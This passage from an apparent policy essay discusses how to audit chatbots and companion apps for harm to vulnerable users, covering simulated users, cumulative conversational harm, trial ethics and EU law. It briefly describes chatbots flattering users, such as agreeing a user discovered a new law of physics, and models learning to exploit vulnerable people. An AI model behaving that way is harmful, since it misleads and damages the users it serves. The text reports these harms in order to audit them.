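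An auditor can reasonably judge how far to trust simulated users by running them through a trial that real people have already completed. If the simulated results show the same differences between groups, the auditor can rely on simulation a bit more for similar questions. If they show big differences where real people showed none, the simulation is reproducing stereotypes.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

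Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems...*, argues that most audits would miss important harms even if they did all of this well. Auditors typically send single questions to a model with no memory, compare broad groups such as men and women, and run the test only once. But a chatbot that adapts to its user behaves differently after 500 messages than after one. Two people in the same group can also take the same reply in opposite ways, and one person's reaction can change over time. Cha gives the example of a user who at first likes recommendations for food from her own culture and later finds them stereotyped.

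Cha thinks better personalisation wouldn't solve this, because the system would have to learn from its mistakes. People whose needs differ from the default would suffer more of those mistakes, do more work to correct them and have to reveal more about themselves. She proposes letting users flag a harmful reply during the conversation, say why if they want to, and see how others in a similar position described the same problem. She wants these reports both to inform the developer and to change what the system does next for that user.

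The argument that harms build up is convincing, because the worst known cases developed over very long conversations and the effects of relationship-seeking chatbots changed over a month. But it comes from a position paper, which reports no experiment comparing the two kinds of audit. The paper's proposal also covers only what Cha calls experiential harms, which users recognise and feel bad about. Someone whose chatbot agrees that he has discovered a new law of physics won't report a problem, because he is enjoying the conversation. Noticing that a habit is harming you is also part of self-regulation, so user reports would tend to come from the people who need the least protection.

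Fixed groups are still worth testing. A group average describes the group accurately even if it hides members who fared differently, and without it an auditor would not know whether a chatbot is worse for people with depression. She can combine the two approaches by testing at the level of the conversation and then comparing groups. For example, she can put the same request to the model as the first, fiftieth and five-hundredth message, with memory on and off, and see whether the answers get worse faster for some kinds of user. With real users, she can randomly assign a limit on conversation length or a periodic memory reset, and run the interaction test on its effect.

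### Testing on vulnerable people, or leaving them out

Ethics boards often ask researchers to exclude people who are ill or in crisis. This protects those people from the experiment, but they can usually still download the product.

Suppose a companion app has a million users, 100,000 of them vulnerable, and it causes a serious crisis in 1% of the vulnerable users. Releasing it without a test would harm 1,000 people. An audit with 3,136 vulnerable people, half of whom get the app, would harm about 16. If such crises hardly ever happen without the app, 16 cases in the group that got it and none in the other would be clear evidence of harm, and an independent monitor who checked the results as they came in could stop the trial well before the sixteenth case.

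That arithmetic favours testing only if somebody will act on the result. A company that would release the app anyway should not expose anyone to the risk. The 16 are also particular people who agreed to take part, and someone in a crisis may be unable to weigh the risk or may need the payment too badly to refuse. Auditors can reduce these problems by asking for consent while people are well, excluding only people who are too unwell to decide, and having a clinician on call.

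The choice of comparison matters more than the choice of participants. Nobody should try to manipulate depressed people to see whether it works, but an auditor can defend an experiment that gives some users an extra safeguard, such as a limit on late-night use, and leaves the others with the product they already have. An auditor can also ask existing users to stop using the product for two weeks. Both designs show whether the product does harm, without adding to the risks participants already face.

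It also makes sense to test the system on simulated users first, then healthy volunteers, then people with mild problems, and to stop at whatever stage it fails. The most obvious dangers should then come to light before people with serious problems take part.

### What European law requires

The European Union has the most detailed relevant rules, several of which changed in 2026, but none requires a company to test whether its system affects vulnerable users differently.

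Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation and distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The list does not include low self-control, loneliness or grief. A lonely or impulsive user would be covered only if they also fit a listed category or the system fell under a separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers effects as well as aims, so a company couldn't excuse itself by saying that its model had learned to exploit disabled users without anyone intending it.

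In *Social media dependency with the precision of an algorithm*, Maurin Hakala argues that the article defines vulnerability too narrowly and treats it as fixed, so it misses the dependency that a system itself creates. The criticism is fair, since someone can become vulnerable by using a product. But everyone lacks self-control sometimes, and a ban on exploiting that would cover much ordinary advertising. An audit with a preset harm margin might set the limit better than a longer list of vulnerabilities, because it would measure who was harmed and how badly.

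Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities unchanged. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which both apply.

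Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its amended form, comes closest to a duty to consider different groups. Before they first use a high-risk AI system, public bodies, private companies that provide public services and certain others must list the groups it is likely to affect and the specific harms it could do them. That covers the first step of an audit but doesn't require them to measure the effects on each group. Most coaching apps and companions don't count as high-risk, although a state school that uses an AI tutor to assess its students might be covered. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

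The Digital Services Act is more promising for chatbots because it requires independent audits. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI has to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

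It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the DSA's audit rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while most people mainly use the chat. They think there is a case that the chat is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, the audits could examine how ChatGPT ranks news sites and leave out its conversations with lonely people. The rules don't apply to smaller services, which probably include most companion apps and health coaches.

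The designation also lets researchers vetted by regulators request data from OpenAI to study such risks. Before the designation, Kempermann and colleagues hoped that such access would allow tests like theirs on real conversations. Chat logs alone would have the same weakness as surveys, so researchers would learn more from group-by-group results of experiments the company has already run.

### Recording who is vulnerable

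Breaking results down by group requires knowing who belongs to which group. European data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as health or ethnic origin. Volunteers in a trial can give explicit consent, but a company checking its effects on millions of ordinary users needs another legal basis.

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a, which lets companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission from high-risk systems to other AI systems whose biases are likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies this by the public interest in protecting people from bias. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.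 The EU's data-protection authorities had asked for such limits in January, according to the National Law Review. A separate proposal to amend the general data-protection rules was still going through the legislative process in July, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports.

It isn't clear whether a coach that works less well for depressed people counts as "biased" under Article 4a, though a harmful effect on their health would be a strong argument that it does. The article also explicitly creates no obligation for these other systems, so a company that doesn't want to know can choose not to test.

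Another condition bars the company from passing the sensitive data to other parties or giving them access to it. On a plain reading, this excludes an independent auditor. The auditor could still write the analysis and have the company run it on its own computers, but would have to trust the company to label its users correctly.

The restriction is sensible because a company could exploit users if it had a list of those who are depressed, in debt or bad at resisting temptation. The people who run the product therefore shouldn't be able to see such a list. Answers to a questionnaire about planning and self-control are usually ordinary personal data, so self-regulation is easier to record than depression. But a company can also collect those answers, and use them to sell things, under looser rules.
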